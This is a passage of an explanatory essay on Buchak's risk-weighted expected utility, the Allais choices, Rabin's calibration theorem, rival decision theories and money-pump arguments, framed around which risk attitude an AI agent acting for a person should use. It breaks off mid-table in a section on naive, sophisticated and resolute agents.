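# Risk-weighted expected utility and whose risk attitude an AI should adopt when it acts for people

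## Expected utility, risk aversion and the independence axiom

Risk-weighted expected utility is a theory of rational choice between options with uncertain results. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed it as an alternative to expected utility theory, the standard account in economics and philosophy, because she thought the standard account left too little room for people to differ in how cautious they are. The issue has become practical because companies are building AI agents, which act for people with little supervision. An agent that books, invests or plans for someone will often have to choose between a safe option and a riskier one with a better possible result.

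*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates the problem using two people planning a dinner out. Nate and Kate both value dinner at Restaurant A, a fashionable new place that takes no reservations, more than twice as much as dinner at Restaurant B, a mediocre one that does. Both think they have about a 50% chance of a table at A and are certain of one at B. Nate tries A, while Kate goes to B. They agree about the food and the odds, so an AI assistant that knew only their values and the probabilities could not choose correctly for both. It would also need to know their risk attitudes, meaning how much weight each gives to an option's worse and better possible outcomes, beyond the value and probability of those outcomes.

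### Gambles and expected utility

A gamble, as decision theorists use the word, is an option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. Trying Restaurant A is a gamble with two outcomes, dinner at A or no dinner, each with probability 0.5. A utility function, written u, gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

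EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose that, for both Nate and Kate, dinner at A has a utility of 10, dinner at B has 4 and no dinner has 0. Trying A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, compared with 4 for B. Under expected utility theory, a rational person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, so if these numbers are right for Kate, she ought to try A too. Whether they are right for her depends on what utility is, which is disputed.

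An average also leaves out how the payoffs are spread. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe three bets with payoffs in units of utility. The first yields 10 on heads and −1 on tails. The second yields 1,000,010 on heads and −1,000,001 on tails. The third is a lottery with a million balls, one of which yields 5,499,999 while every other ball yields −1. All three have an expected utility of 4.5, so an expected utility maximizer is indifferent among them, but almost nobody else would be.

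### Two reasons for refusing a bet

Economists usually define risk aversion as a pattern of preference, whatever the person's reasons for it, and *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) starts from the same definition. A person is risk averse about a good, such as money, if she always prefers a sure amount of it to a gamble that yields the same amount on average. For example, she would take $50 over a fair coin flip between $0 and $100.

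In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who would both take the $50. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy, so the second $50 is worth much less to her than the first. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Alice's caution comes from the diminishing marginal value of money, while Bob's is pure risk aversion, the caution that remains even when a person values every extra unit of the good equally.

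Expected utility theory has one way of representing both of them. The coin flip is worth 0.5u($0) + 0.5u($100), so anyone who prefers the sure $50 must have a u($50) larger than that. Rearranged, this gives

u($50) − u($0) > u($100) − u($50)

and the first $50 must add more utility than the second. That is a fair description of Alice. It is false of Bob, if utility is supposed to measure how much he values the money.

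A person can also seem risk averse only because extra copies of a good are worth little to him. Stefánsson and Bradley retell a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he is fond of. He declines to trade it for an even chance of three copies or none, and a decision analyst concludes that he is risk averse. The gambler replies that he has trained himself to be risk neutral, and that he declined because a second and third copy are almost worthless to him, so he would be risking a book he values for almost no gain. An assistant that drew the analyst's conclusion would make timid choices for a man who has no objection to risk.

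The distinction matters even for predicting what people choose, because the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that a curved utility function predicts choices between small bets badly. Stefánsson sets out the reasoning in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Suppose someone refuses a coin flip between losing $10 and gaining $11. If diminishing marginal utility explains her refusal, the eleventh dollar above her present wealth is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as the tenth dollar below it. If she would still refuse the flip when she was $21 richer, the value of a dollar falls by at least another eleventh over that stretch, and the same holds for each further $21 at which she would refuse. By Rabin's calculation, the 880th dollar above her present wealth is worth at most 1/2,000 as much to her as the last dollar she already has. Under the same explanation, Rabin's general theorem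 implies that someone who refuses a flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse a flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum.

Hardly anyone has preferences like that, so Rabin's theorem makes it hard to believe that the declining value of money explains all the caution people show. The theorem does not establish that people are like Bob, though. Rabin himself proposed loss aversion as the explanation, meaning that people weigh losses from their present position more heavily than equal gains.

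### What utility measures

There are two main readings of utility, and much of the later argument turns on which one is in play.

On the first view, utility measures how much a person values outcomes, so maximizing expected utility requires her to be risk-neutral about value. She may be cautious with money because money matters less to her as she gets more of it, but she may not be cautious with value itself, which means Bob and Kate are making mistakes.

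On the second view, utility is a number that represents a person's preferences, provided they are consistent enough for such numbers to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) associates this view with mid-twentieth-century decision theorists and with economists today. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory, obtained the numbers from gambles. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, the utility of an outcome in the middle is the chance of the best outcome at which a gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. If Kate is indifferent between the two restaurants when her chance of a table at A is 75%, dinner at B has a utility of 0.75 for her, even though she values it at less than half of dinner at A. A 50% chance at A has an expected utility of only 0.5,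 so on this view she maximizes expected utility by going to B.

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma imagines a patient who values each of her remaining years of life equally. One treatment is certain to shorten her life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. The average loss is 2 years with the safer treatment and 1.8 with the riskier one, so the first reading of utility requires the riskier one. Intuitively, either choice seems rational. On the second reading, if losing 18 years has a utility of 0 and losing none has a utility of 1, the riskier treatment has an expected utility of 0.9. The patient may therefore take the safer one as long as losing two years has a utility above 0.9. If utility were strictly proportional to years, that utility would be 16/18, or about 0.89. A small departure from proportionality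 is enough to permit the safer choice, but her utilities then reflect her caution as well as how much she values her years.

Defenders of the second reading doubt that people can say how much they value outcomes without considering which gambles they would accept. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that disliking risk and caring less about extra units of a good are different attitudes, whether or not anyone can measure them precisely by introspection. They add that an adviser who recommends an option because it has the highest expected utility needs utilities that exist before the choice and independently of it. This objection is serious but perhaps not decisive, since an adviser could infer utilities from a client's past choices and apply them to new ones.

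An AI assistant also has a simpler reason to keep the two attitudes separate. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare Kate with Tate, who dislikes the food at A but is neutral about risk. Both go to B. An assistant that stored a single score for "try Restaurant A" would treat them alike. It would make a mistake once A began taking reservations, because Kate would then want to go and Tate would not. Scoring the dinners instead of the plans would avoid that error, but the score for B would still combine how much Kate likes B with how much she dislikes uncertainty.

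### The independence axiom

The second reading accommodates Kate and Bob only if their preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, usually listed as four axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that some utility function represents a person as maximizing expected utility exactly when her preferences satisfy these axioms. Completeness requires that she can compare any two gambles. Transitivity requires that if she finds one gamble at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she finds the first at least as good as the third. Continuity requires that if she ranks a gamble between a better and a worse one, she finds some mixture of those two exactly as good as it. Critics have attacked the first three axioms, but the dispute about risk centers on the fourth, independence.

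The independence axiom is the rule that a preference between two gambles must not change when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Write L ≽ M for "L is at least as good as M". Then for any gambles L, M and N, and any probability p greater than 0 and no greater than 1:

L ≽ M if and only if {L, p; N, 1 − p} ≽ {M, p; N, 1 − p}

Suppose Kate learns that her evening has a 30% chance of being cancelled, whichever restaurant she has picked. The cancelled evening is the same either way, so under the axiom it must not change her preference between the restaurants. The idea, as Stefánsson puts it, is that only the features in which two gambles differ should govern the choice between them. Expected utility satisfies the axiom because the shared part adds the same amount, (1 − p) × EU(N), to both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

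### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people do not let the shared part cancel. Buchak gives them in this form, here with the order of the two choices reversed:

| | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
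| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. Gamble 1 guarantees them a million dollars, and the chance of five million does not seem worth even a small risk of getting nothing. In the second choice, they will probably get nothing whichever gamble they take, and the odds of winning are almost the same, so they choose the larger prize.

No utility function fits both choices. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so set u($0) = 0 and u($1 million) = 1, and call the utility of $5 million v. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

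1 > 0.89 + 0.1v, and so v < 1.1.

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires

0.1v > 0.11, and so v > 1.1.

The argument does not depend on how much anyone values money. No value of v is consistent with both the theory and these preferences, so neither diminishing marginal value nor the second reading of utility can reconcile them.

*How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) decomposes the two choices in a way that shows the conflict comes from independence. Each gamble can be treated as a draw from 100 tickets. In both choices, 11 of the tickets offer the same two alternatives, a sure million or a gamble with a 10/11 chance of five million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. The other 89 tickets pay a million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option a person picks. The axiom implies that those 89 tickets should not affect which option a person prefers,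 but they do for people who choose as Allais expected.

Buchak writes that most people choose this way, but the newer evidence supports a weaker claim. Gneezy and colleagues ran the experiment with students in Nairobi, with a top prize of about $400, or four to five months of a typical participant's income. When the prizes were hypothetical, 38.4% made the Allais pair of choices and 7.5% made the opposite inconsistent pair. When the money was real, each student made only one of the two choices, so the test compared groups. In the first choice 56.0% took the safer option, and in the second 31.8% did, whereas independence predicts equal shares. With prizes a hundred times smaller, the gap shrank from about 24 percentage points to about 10. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments and called the pattern fragile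 because it depends on the payoffs and on how the experimenter presents the gambles. The Allais choices seem to be common but not universal, and more common when the stakes are high. An assistant acting for one person has to follow that person's attitude to risk, even if most people's is different.

Whether the Allais choices are irrational is less settled. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, made these choices himself, then decided they were a mistake and changed his mind. According to Stefánsson, most economists still regard expected utility as the right standard for rational choice, even where it fails to describe how people choose.

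Others keep the theory and redescribe the outcomes. They argue that leaving with nothing is worse after turning down a certain million, because it brings disappointment. If the disappointment lowers utility by d, the first condition becomes v < 1.1 + 0.1d, and the contradiction disappears. But for someone who values five million at 1.5 times one million, d must exceed 4, so the disappointment would have to be more than four times as bad as the million is good. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, worries more generally that if theorists may divide outcomes as finely as they like, the axioms may no longer rule out much.

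Buchak accepts the Allais choices as rational, as do Stefánsson and Bradley. This means giving up expected utility theory in its standard form. Buchak's replacement fits the choices by representing risk attitudes separately in its formula.

People can ignore this dispute when they decide for themselves, because they apply their own risk attitude just by choosing, but they cannot ignore it when they decide for someone else. Thoma points out that if several risk attitudes are rational, a patient's values and the probabilities do not determine which treatment a doctor or relative should choose for her. An AI that chooses for its user is in the same position. It will act on some risk attitude whether or not anyone picked one deliberately, so the question is which one it should use.

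## How risk-weighted expected utility is calculated

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) combines a person's utilities, her probabilities, and a risk function that represents her risk attitude. Because the risk function accounts for her caution, her utilities only need to measure how much she values each outcome.

The simplest way to understand the formula is to calculate an ordinary expected utility in an unusual order. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, describes a man who must choose between a dull but stable job, with a utility of 4, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing, which would leave him in a worse job (utility 1). It has a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of spectacular success (7). The usual sum is

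0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.29 × 6 + 0.01 × 7 = 4.01

and expected utility theory favors the start-up by a hair. He can reach the same number by starting from the worst outcome and adding the possible improvements. He is sure of at least 1. He has an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more than that, a 30% chance of getting at least another 2, and a 1% chance of one more:

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

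REU follows the second procedure with one change. Before multiplying an improvement by its probability, the man puts the probability through his risk function, r. If x₁ is the worst outcome, xₙ the best, and Pᵢ the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, then

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Collecting the terms for each outcome gives the utility of xᵢ a total weight of r(Pᵢ) − r(Pᵢ₊₁). If r(p) = p, this weight is the probability of xᵢ, so the result is expected utility.

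### Cautious and risk-seeking functions

Buchak works the example with two other risk functions. The stable job is worth 4 in every case, because its outcome is certain and there are no possible improvements to weigh. With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 3.10, so the man should take the stable job. With r(p) = √p, the start-up is worth 4.88, and he should join it much more enthusiastically than an expected utility maximizer would.

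| Result of the start-up | Utility | Probability | Chance of at least this | Weight if r(p) = p² | Weight if r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1 | 20% | 100% | 36% | 11% |
| Moderate success | 4 | 50% | 80% | 55% | 35% |
| Great success | 6 | 29% | 30% | 9% | 45% |
| Spectacular success | 7 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 10% |

The function p² is convex. Its curve bends upward and lies below the line r(p) = p, so the less likely an improvement is, the less weight it gets relative to its probability. Buchak calls people with convex functions risk-avoidant. The function √p is concave and lies above the line, and she calls people with concave functions risk-inclined.

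Published sources sometimes reverse these labels. Briggs (2015) swaps "convex" and "concave" in a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*. Clatterbuck and colleagues write in their appendix that exponents below 1 make an agent risk averse, but their own example squares the probabilities and produces a cautious agent. Developers implementing the formula can check the direction with a coin flip, because r(0.5) must be below 0.5 for a cautious person.

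Real risk functions probably have a more complicated shape than either example. Diecidue, Schmidt and Zank (2006), in *Parametric Weighting Functions*, cite many experiments in which people gave too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. That implies a function that is concave near 0 and convex near 1, which no single power of p can match. The square is convenient for examples, but an assistant should not assume that it describes its user.

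### The treatment case

Thoma's patient values all her remaining years equally and must choose between losing two years for certain and a 10% chance of losing 18. Let the utility of losing a number of years be minus that number. The safer treatment is worth −2. For the riskier one, the worst outcome is −18, and there is a 90% chance of an improvement of 18:

REU = −18 + r(0.9) × 18

With r(p) = p, the REU is −1.8, so a risk-neutral patient takes the riskier treatment. With r(p) = p², r(0.9) is 0.81 and the REU is −3.42, so a patient with this risk function takes the safer treatment. Her certainty equivalent, the sure loss she finds as bad as the gamble, is 3.42 years.

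The safer treatment would be better for her even if she were much less cautious. It is better whenever r(0.9) is below 16/18, or about 0.889. If r(p) is a power of p, any exponent above about 1.12 is enough. Even a mild risk attitude can therefore change a choice this close. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions* (Thoma 2025) describes a real example from a 1997 study of men with enlarged prostates. For an otherwise healthy 70-year-old, a risk-neutral calculation favored immediate surgery, but one that assumed mild to moderate risk aversion favored watchful waiting.

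### The worse of two draws

The squared probability used to calculate −3.42 has a concrete interpretation. Suppose someone draws the outcome of a gamble twice, independently, and keeps the worse result. If a single draw has probability p of reaching a given level, the worse of the two reaches it with probability p², because both draws must reach it. A person with r(p) = p² therefore values a gamble at the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws.

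For the riskier treatment, both draws avoid the bad outcome with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The worse draw is a loss of 18 years with probability 0.19, so its expected loss is 0.19 × 18 = 3.42 years. The patient will undergo the treatment only once, so the second draw is imaginary. It represents how pessimistic she is when she evaluates the gamble, and it doesn't change what she believes about her chances.

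Other risk functions can be read the same way. With r(p) = p³, she values a gamble at the expected utility of the worst of three independent draws from it. With the concave function r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)², she values it at the expected utility of the better of two.

It also shows what the caution costs. The worse of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them, so for r(p) = p²

REU = expected utility − ½ × (average gap between two independent draws)

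In the treatment case, two independent draws differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the gap is then 18 years, so the average gap is 3.24 years. Subtracting half of that, 1.62, from the expected value of −1.8 again gives −3.42. The patient behaves as if the spread of outcomes were itself a loss of 1.62 years of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a different interpretation, in which the risk function determines how a person divides her concern among her possible future selves, and a convex function favors those who turn out worst off.

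### Fitting the Allais choices

Under expected utility, the Allais choices required v, the utility of five million, to be both below and above 1.1, with nothing at 0 and one million at 1. Under REU the two conditions become

1 > r(0.99) + r(0.10)(v − 1)

r(0.10)v > r(0.11)

With r(p) = p², the two conditions reduce to v < 2.99 and v > 1.21. Any v in that range fits both choices, so a cautious person who values five million twice as much as one million (v = 2) can make the Allais choices consistently.

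Risk-weighted expected utility fits both choices because it gives the same one-in-a-hundred chance a different weight in each. Moving from certainty to a 99% chance of at least a million lowers the weight on that million by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. Moving from an 11% chance of winning to a 10% chance lowers the weight by only 0.0121 − 0.0100 = 0.0021. The first reduction is more than nine times the second, which agrees with what people say about giving up a sure thing.

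Squaring p doesn't fit everyone who chooses this way. Bob, who values each dollar equally, has v = 5, which is outside the range. He needs a more cautious function. If it is a power of p, its exponent must be at least a little above 2.25.

The calculation treats the prizes as final outcomes, but in Buchak's theory an outcome includes everything the person cares about, and most of that is still uncertain after they win a million dollars. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that the theory's fit with the Allais choices is doubtful when outcomes are described this fully. They find that the model in Buchak's book is risk-seeking on one natural formulation of the Allais gambles. An assistant that evaluates a bet in isolation could therefore judge it differently from one that also considers the user's other uncertainties, even if both use the same risk function.

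### Why the outcomes have to be ranked

The ranking predates Buchak's work. The obvious way to modify expected utility is to replace each probability with a weight and keep the rest of the formula, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky did in their 1979 prospect theory. But weights attached to separate probabilities need not add up to 1. Suppose someone values each dollar equally and squares every probability. To her, a sure $100 is worth 100, and a coin flip between $100 and $101 is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25. She would choose the sure $100 over the flip, even though the flip can't leave her with less and may leave her with more.

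This breaks statewise dominance, the rule that people should prefer an option that gives a better outcome however things turn out. The coin flip's lower prize only equals the sure $100, but adding a dollar to both prizes makes the flip better in every case and hardly changes its calculated value, so it still ranks below the sure $100. Kahneman and Tversky supposed that people remove dominated options before evaluating the rest, but that step can make preferences intransitive.

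The economist John Quiggin found a better solution in 1982, which he called anticipated utility. He applied the weighting function to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of getting a given outcome or better, instead of to the probability of each outcome. The weights are differences between successive values of a single function that runs from 0 to 1, so they add up to 1, and improving an outcome can never lower the total. With r(p) = p², the coin flip is worth 100 + 0.25 × 1 = 100.25. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the 1979 formula in their summary of prospect theory. An agent built on that formula without the editing step would have the problem that Quiggin solved.

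Several other theories in the rank-dependent family followed Quiggin's. Menahem Yaari published his dual theory in 1987. David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa developed Choquet expected utility, which also covers events with unknown probabilities. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman revised prospect theory to use cumulative weights. Buchak published her book in 2013.

Her formula rearranges into Quiggin's, so the two theories recommend the same choices when the utilities, probabilities and weights are the same. She added an argument that such choices are rational, and a foundation in which the probabilities are the person's own degrees of belief. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt considers that foundation the theory's main formal innovation.

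### What replaces the independence axiom

Buchak's theory rests on a representation theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. If a person's preferences satisfy her axioms, exactly one probability function and one risk function represent them, along with a utility function whose zero and unit can be chosen freely. An observer could therefore work out all three functions from a rich enough set of preferences, without relying on introspection.

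The axioms replace independence with a version restricted to comonotonic gambles. Two gambles are comonotonic if no state is better than another under one gamble and worse under the other. Under this version, when two gambles share an outcome in some state, replacing it in both with another outcome does not change which gamble a person prefers, as long as all the gambles involved are comonotonic with one another.

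Diecidue and colleagues state the condition for gambles with known probabilities, describing each gamble by its chances of reaching at least the second-worst outcome, at least the third-worst, and so on. If two gambles share one of these chances, changing it by the same amount in both must not change the preference between them.

The weaker axiom doesn't apply to the Allais tickets. Suppose that in Gamble 2 ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 11 pay five million and the other 89 pay one million. Ticket 1 is then worse than any of the 89. In Gamble 3 ticket 1 pays one million and those 89 pay nothing, so ticket 1 is better than any of them. Because the order has reversed, the axiom allows a person to change her preference when the payoff on the 89 tickets changes.

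Kate's choice of restaurant is a more ordinary example. With r(p) = p², trying Restaurant A is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to her, and dinner at B is worth 4. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that a friend will take her to A whatever she has planned. Planning to try A then gives her a 75% chance of eating there, which is worth 0.5625 × 10 = 5.625. Planning on B gives her an even chance of A or B, which is worth 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.5. The friend's offer is the same under both plans, but it changes Kate's preference from B to A. An assistant that relied on a record that "Kate prefers the reservation" would choose the wrong plan for her that evening.

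Not every shared possibility has this effect. Diecidue and colleagues show that, within the rank-dependent family, power functions such as p² keep the preference between two gambles unchanged when both are mixed with the worst outcome in the same proportion. If Kate's evening has a 30% chance of being cancelled, and cancellation is as bad for her as no dinner, both of her options lose 51% of their value and she still prefers B. Many people violate even this condition by choosing a sure prize over a likely larger one, then reversing their choice when both chances shrink by the same proportion. Allais described that pattern too, and no power function can fit it.

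### Rabin's theorem and the alternative of curved utility

A simpler theory would keep independence and explain all of a person's caution with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the last. Rabin's calibration theorem is the main argument against doing this for money, and it applies even to a person who refuses a small bet only at some levels of wealth. In one of Rabin's examples, which Armendt repeats, a person refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $105 whenever she has less than $350,000. The simpler theory then implies that when she has $340,000, she will also refuse a flip between losing $4,000 and gaining $635,670.

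REU can explain the small refusal without implying the large one. Someone who values every dollar equally refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 if her r(0.5) is below 100/210, or about 0.476. She requires the same ratio of gain to loss at any stakes, so if her r(0.5) is 0.47, she refuses that flip but accepts one between losing $1,000 and gaining $1,200.

Armendt doubts that the theorem is as damaging to expected utility as it looks, at least when applied to one person at one time. The argument works only if the person's present preferences include refusing the small bet in many situations she isn't in. Armendt says he might refuse to risk $100 to win $110 today but would take the bet if he were $100,000 richer, so the argument wouldn't apply to him. He thinks the theorem is a problem for economists who use one utility curve for a whole population with different levels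 of wealth. He doesn't claim that curved utility explains all caution.

*Calibrating the Subjective* (Whitmeyer, 2024) also limits the reach of Rabin's theorem. When the probabilities are the person's own and not given in advance, refusing a bet implies only that she refuses more extreme and less desirable bets. An assistant serving one user would therefore have to learn how her attitude to small bets varies with her wealth before using the theorem to rule out curved utility.

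REU may have a calibration problem of its own. Yu (2026), in *Deliberation, Learning Conditional Probability, and Risk*, considers a gamble with a 1% chance of a loss, a 1% chance of a gain and a 98% chance of no change. The gain must outweigh the loss by a factor of at least

(1 − r(0.99)) / r(0.01)

in utility. For someone who values money linearly and makes the Allais choices, 1 − r(0.99) must be more than four times r(0.10). If r is convex at small probabilities, r(0.10) is more than ten times r(0.01). The factor is therefore above 40, and this person wouldn't accept a 1% risk of losing $50,000 for an equal chance of gaining less than $2 million.

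The problem remains even if the utility function is concave. Yu considers a person with $5 million whose utility function belongs to a standard family of concave functions, in which her attitude to risking a given proportion of her wealth stays the same as her wealth changes. Whichever function in the family she has, she demands a gain of at least 40 times the loss for any loss above about $257,000.

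With r(p) = p², the factor is 0.0199/0.0001 = 199, which is far above the minimum and compares with 3 for an even coin flip. In terms of the two draws, a gain with a 1% chance counts only if both draws produce it, while a loss with a 1% chance counts if either does. This seems a strange way to treat a gamble that will probably change nothing.

Earlier calibration results against rank-dependent theories relied on stronger assumptions. William Neilson's result (2001) assumed that the person refuses a small bet at every level of wealth, and Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal's (2008) assumed that her initial wealth is uncertain. Yu's result needs neither assumption, but it does require the risk function to be convex at small probabilities. Yu finds this plausible given the reasoning behind the Allais choices. But the experiments that Diecidue and colleagues cite suggest that the function is concave there,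 in which case the step from 4 to 40 fails. Yu's result is a good reason not to give an assistant r(p) = p² as an all-purpose setting, but a weaker reason to abandon rank-dependent weights. Yu also accepts that it is a matter of judgment whether a factor of 40 is absurd.

### The main rivals

Other theories also permit the patient to take the safer treatment, but they represent her caution in different parts of the calculation. In the table, u, v and Des measure how good or bad something is, and utility is proportional to years unless the theory itself makes that relationship nonlinear.

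| Theory | Value of the riskier treatment | She takes the safer treatment if |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with concave u | 0.1u(−18) + 0.9u(0) | u(−2) is higher than this |
| REU | −18 + 18r(0.9) | r(0.9) is below 0.889 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | w(0.1)v(−18) | w(0.1) is above v(−2)/v(−18) |
| Weighted-linear utility | −1.8a/(0.1a + 0.9), where a = w(−18)/w(0) | a is above 1.125 |
| Utility of chances | Des(10% chance of −18) | this is below Des(−2) |
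| Utility of riskiness | −1.8 − c, where c is the cost of the risk | c is above 0.2 |

A concave utility function favors the safer treatment if the badness of a loss is proportional to the years lost raised to the power of 1.05, but no concave utility function fits the Allais choices.

Cumulative prospect theory ranks gains and losses separately, measuring both from a reference point such as the person's present position. It describes how people actually choose. In the pattern Armendt says it captures, people take risks for small chances of gain, as when they buy lottery tickets, and pay to avoid small chances of loss, as when they buy insurance. Both attitudes reverse when the gains and losses are more likely, and no single r reproduces the whole pattern.

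The riskier treatment carries a small chance of a large loss, so a typical patient in this theory would probably take the safer one. But the reference point can change other choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues recount Tversky and Kahneman's problem about an epidemic expected to kill 600 people. When Tversky and Kahneman described two programs by the number of lives saved, 72% of subjects chose to save 200 people for certain, but 78% chose the gamble when the same programs were described by the number of deaths. An assistant that copied this pattern would give different advice depending on how its user worded the question.

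Two further approaches still maximize expected value but apply utility to more than final outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, Stefánsson and Bradley let a person assign desirability to chances themselves. Under their theory, a 10% chance of losing 18 years can be more than a tenth as bad as losing them, and the patient takes the safer treatment if that chance is more than a ninth as bad as the loss. Paul Weirich instead adds a separate utility for an option's riskiness to its expected utility. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* notes that he permits different degrees of risk aversion but rules out risk seeking, whereas Stefánsson and Bradley permit both. These theories are flexible, but somebody has to supply the value of each chance or each risk, whereas the risk function is a single curve that applies to every choice.

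REU restricts a person to the same risk function, r, for every bet, whatever the stakes. Armendt asks why a person should be equally cautious about a bet of ten units of utility, about the value of an unexpected $100, and a bet of a billion units, where losing means something like slow death by torture. It seems reasonable to be more careful with the second.

Weighted-linear utility allows for this, because its weights depend on how good the outcomes are and not on their rank. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, defend it as an alternative to both expected utility and REU. The value of an option is

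WLU = Σ w(xᵢ)pᵢu(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ)pᵢ

where w is larger for worse outcomes. Their sample function for money is w($x) = 1/(1 + x^¼), which makes a person nearly risk neutral about safe gambles and much more cautious when she could end up with almost nothing. With that function, the Allais choices fit any v between about 1.64 and 5.83, so even Bob, with his v of 5, can make them. If a patient with 20 years left applied the same function to her remaining years, a would be about 1.42 and she would take the safer treatment.

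Bottomley and Williamson's theory also satisfies an axiom called betweenness, which REU violates. If a person is indifferent between two options, betweenness requires her to value a coin flip between them the same as either one. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² can have either a sure utility of 1 or an even chance of 4 or 0. Both options have an REU of 1. If she flips a fair coin to determine which option she gets, she has a 25% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 1 and a 25% chance of 4, and the REU is 0.5625 × 1 + 0.0625 × 3 = 0.75. She therefore prefers either option to the coin flip, even though she is indifferent between the two.

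## Whether an agent that violates independence chooses badly over time

The Allais choices look reasonable when a person makes each of them once. The main argument against them is that when decisions unfold in stages, someone who violates independence can end up paying for something she could have had for free. If her preferences cause this loss, a designer has a reason to give every agent the neutral function r(p) = p, however cautious its user is.

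*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem makes no reference to exploitation. Defenders of the axioms therefore add money-pump arguments. In these arguments, as Gustafsson describes them in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), agents who violate an axiom but are otherwise rational would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what choices they would face. Their advance knowledge matters because losing to someone better informed isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality.

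### The Allais choice in two stages

The first Allais choice was between a sure $1 million and Gamble 2, which offers $5 million on 10 of 100 tickets, $1 million on 89 and nothing on one. Suppose the draw happens in two stages. With 89% probability, the agent receives $1 million. Otherwise, it chooses between $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Let r(p) = p², and let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2.

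Before the draw, the agent can compare two plans. If it plans to take the million, it gets a million whatever happens, so the plan is worth 1. If it plans to gamble, it faces Gamble 2, which is worth

0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901

and so it plans to take the million. But if it reaches the 11% branch, the other 89 tickets are out of the picture. The gamble is then worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, compared with 1 for the million, and the agent prefers to gamble.

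An agent that foresees this knows that it will end up with Gamble 2, so the tree is worth only 0.9901 to it, even though the tree contains a plan worth 1. It will therefore accept a sure payoff with a utility of 0.995 in place of the tree. Taking the million would have left it better off however the draw went.

With the same numbers, the agent has a reason to refuse free information. Suppose it must choose between the sure million and Gamble 2, and someone offers to tell it first whether the ticket is one of the 11. Without the information, it takes the million, which is worth 1. With the information, it would gamble if it heard "yes", and its choice would make no difference if it heard "no", so the value of its prospects falls to 0.9901. It would give up as much as 0.0099 units of utility to stay ignorant. An expected utility maximizer never has this problem, because it can only gain from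 free information that bears on its choice.

With these utilities, the conflict arises for any risk function p^k with k between about 1.76 and 7.27. Less cautious agents want to gamble both before and after the draw, and more cautious ones want the million both times. So the conflict comes from moderate caution, which also fits the Allais choices. The most cautious rule is maximin, which judges an option only by its worst outcome. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) extends Buchak's theory to include it.

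### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

What the agent loses depends on how it treats its own future choices. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now without considering whether it will follow that plan. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will prefer at each later point and works backward from those predictions. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it later prefers something else.

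| | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value it gives the tree | 1 | 0.9901 | 1 |
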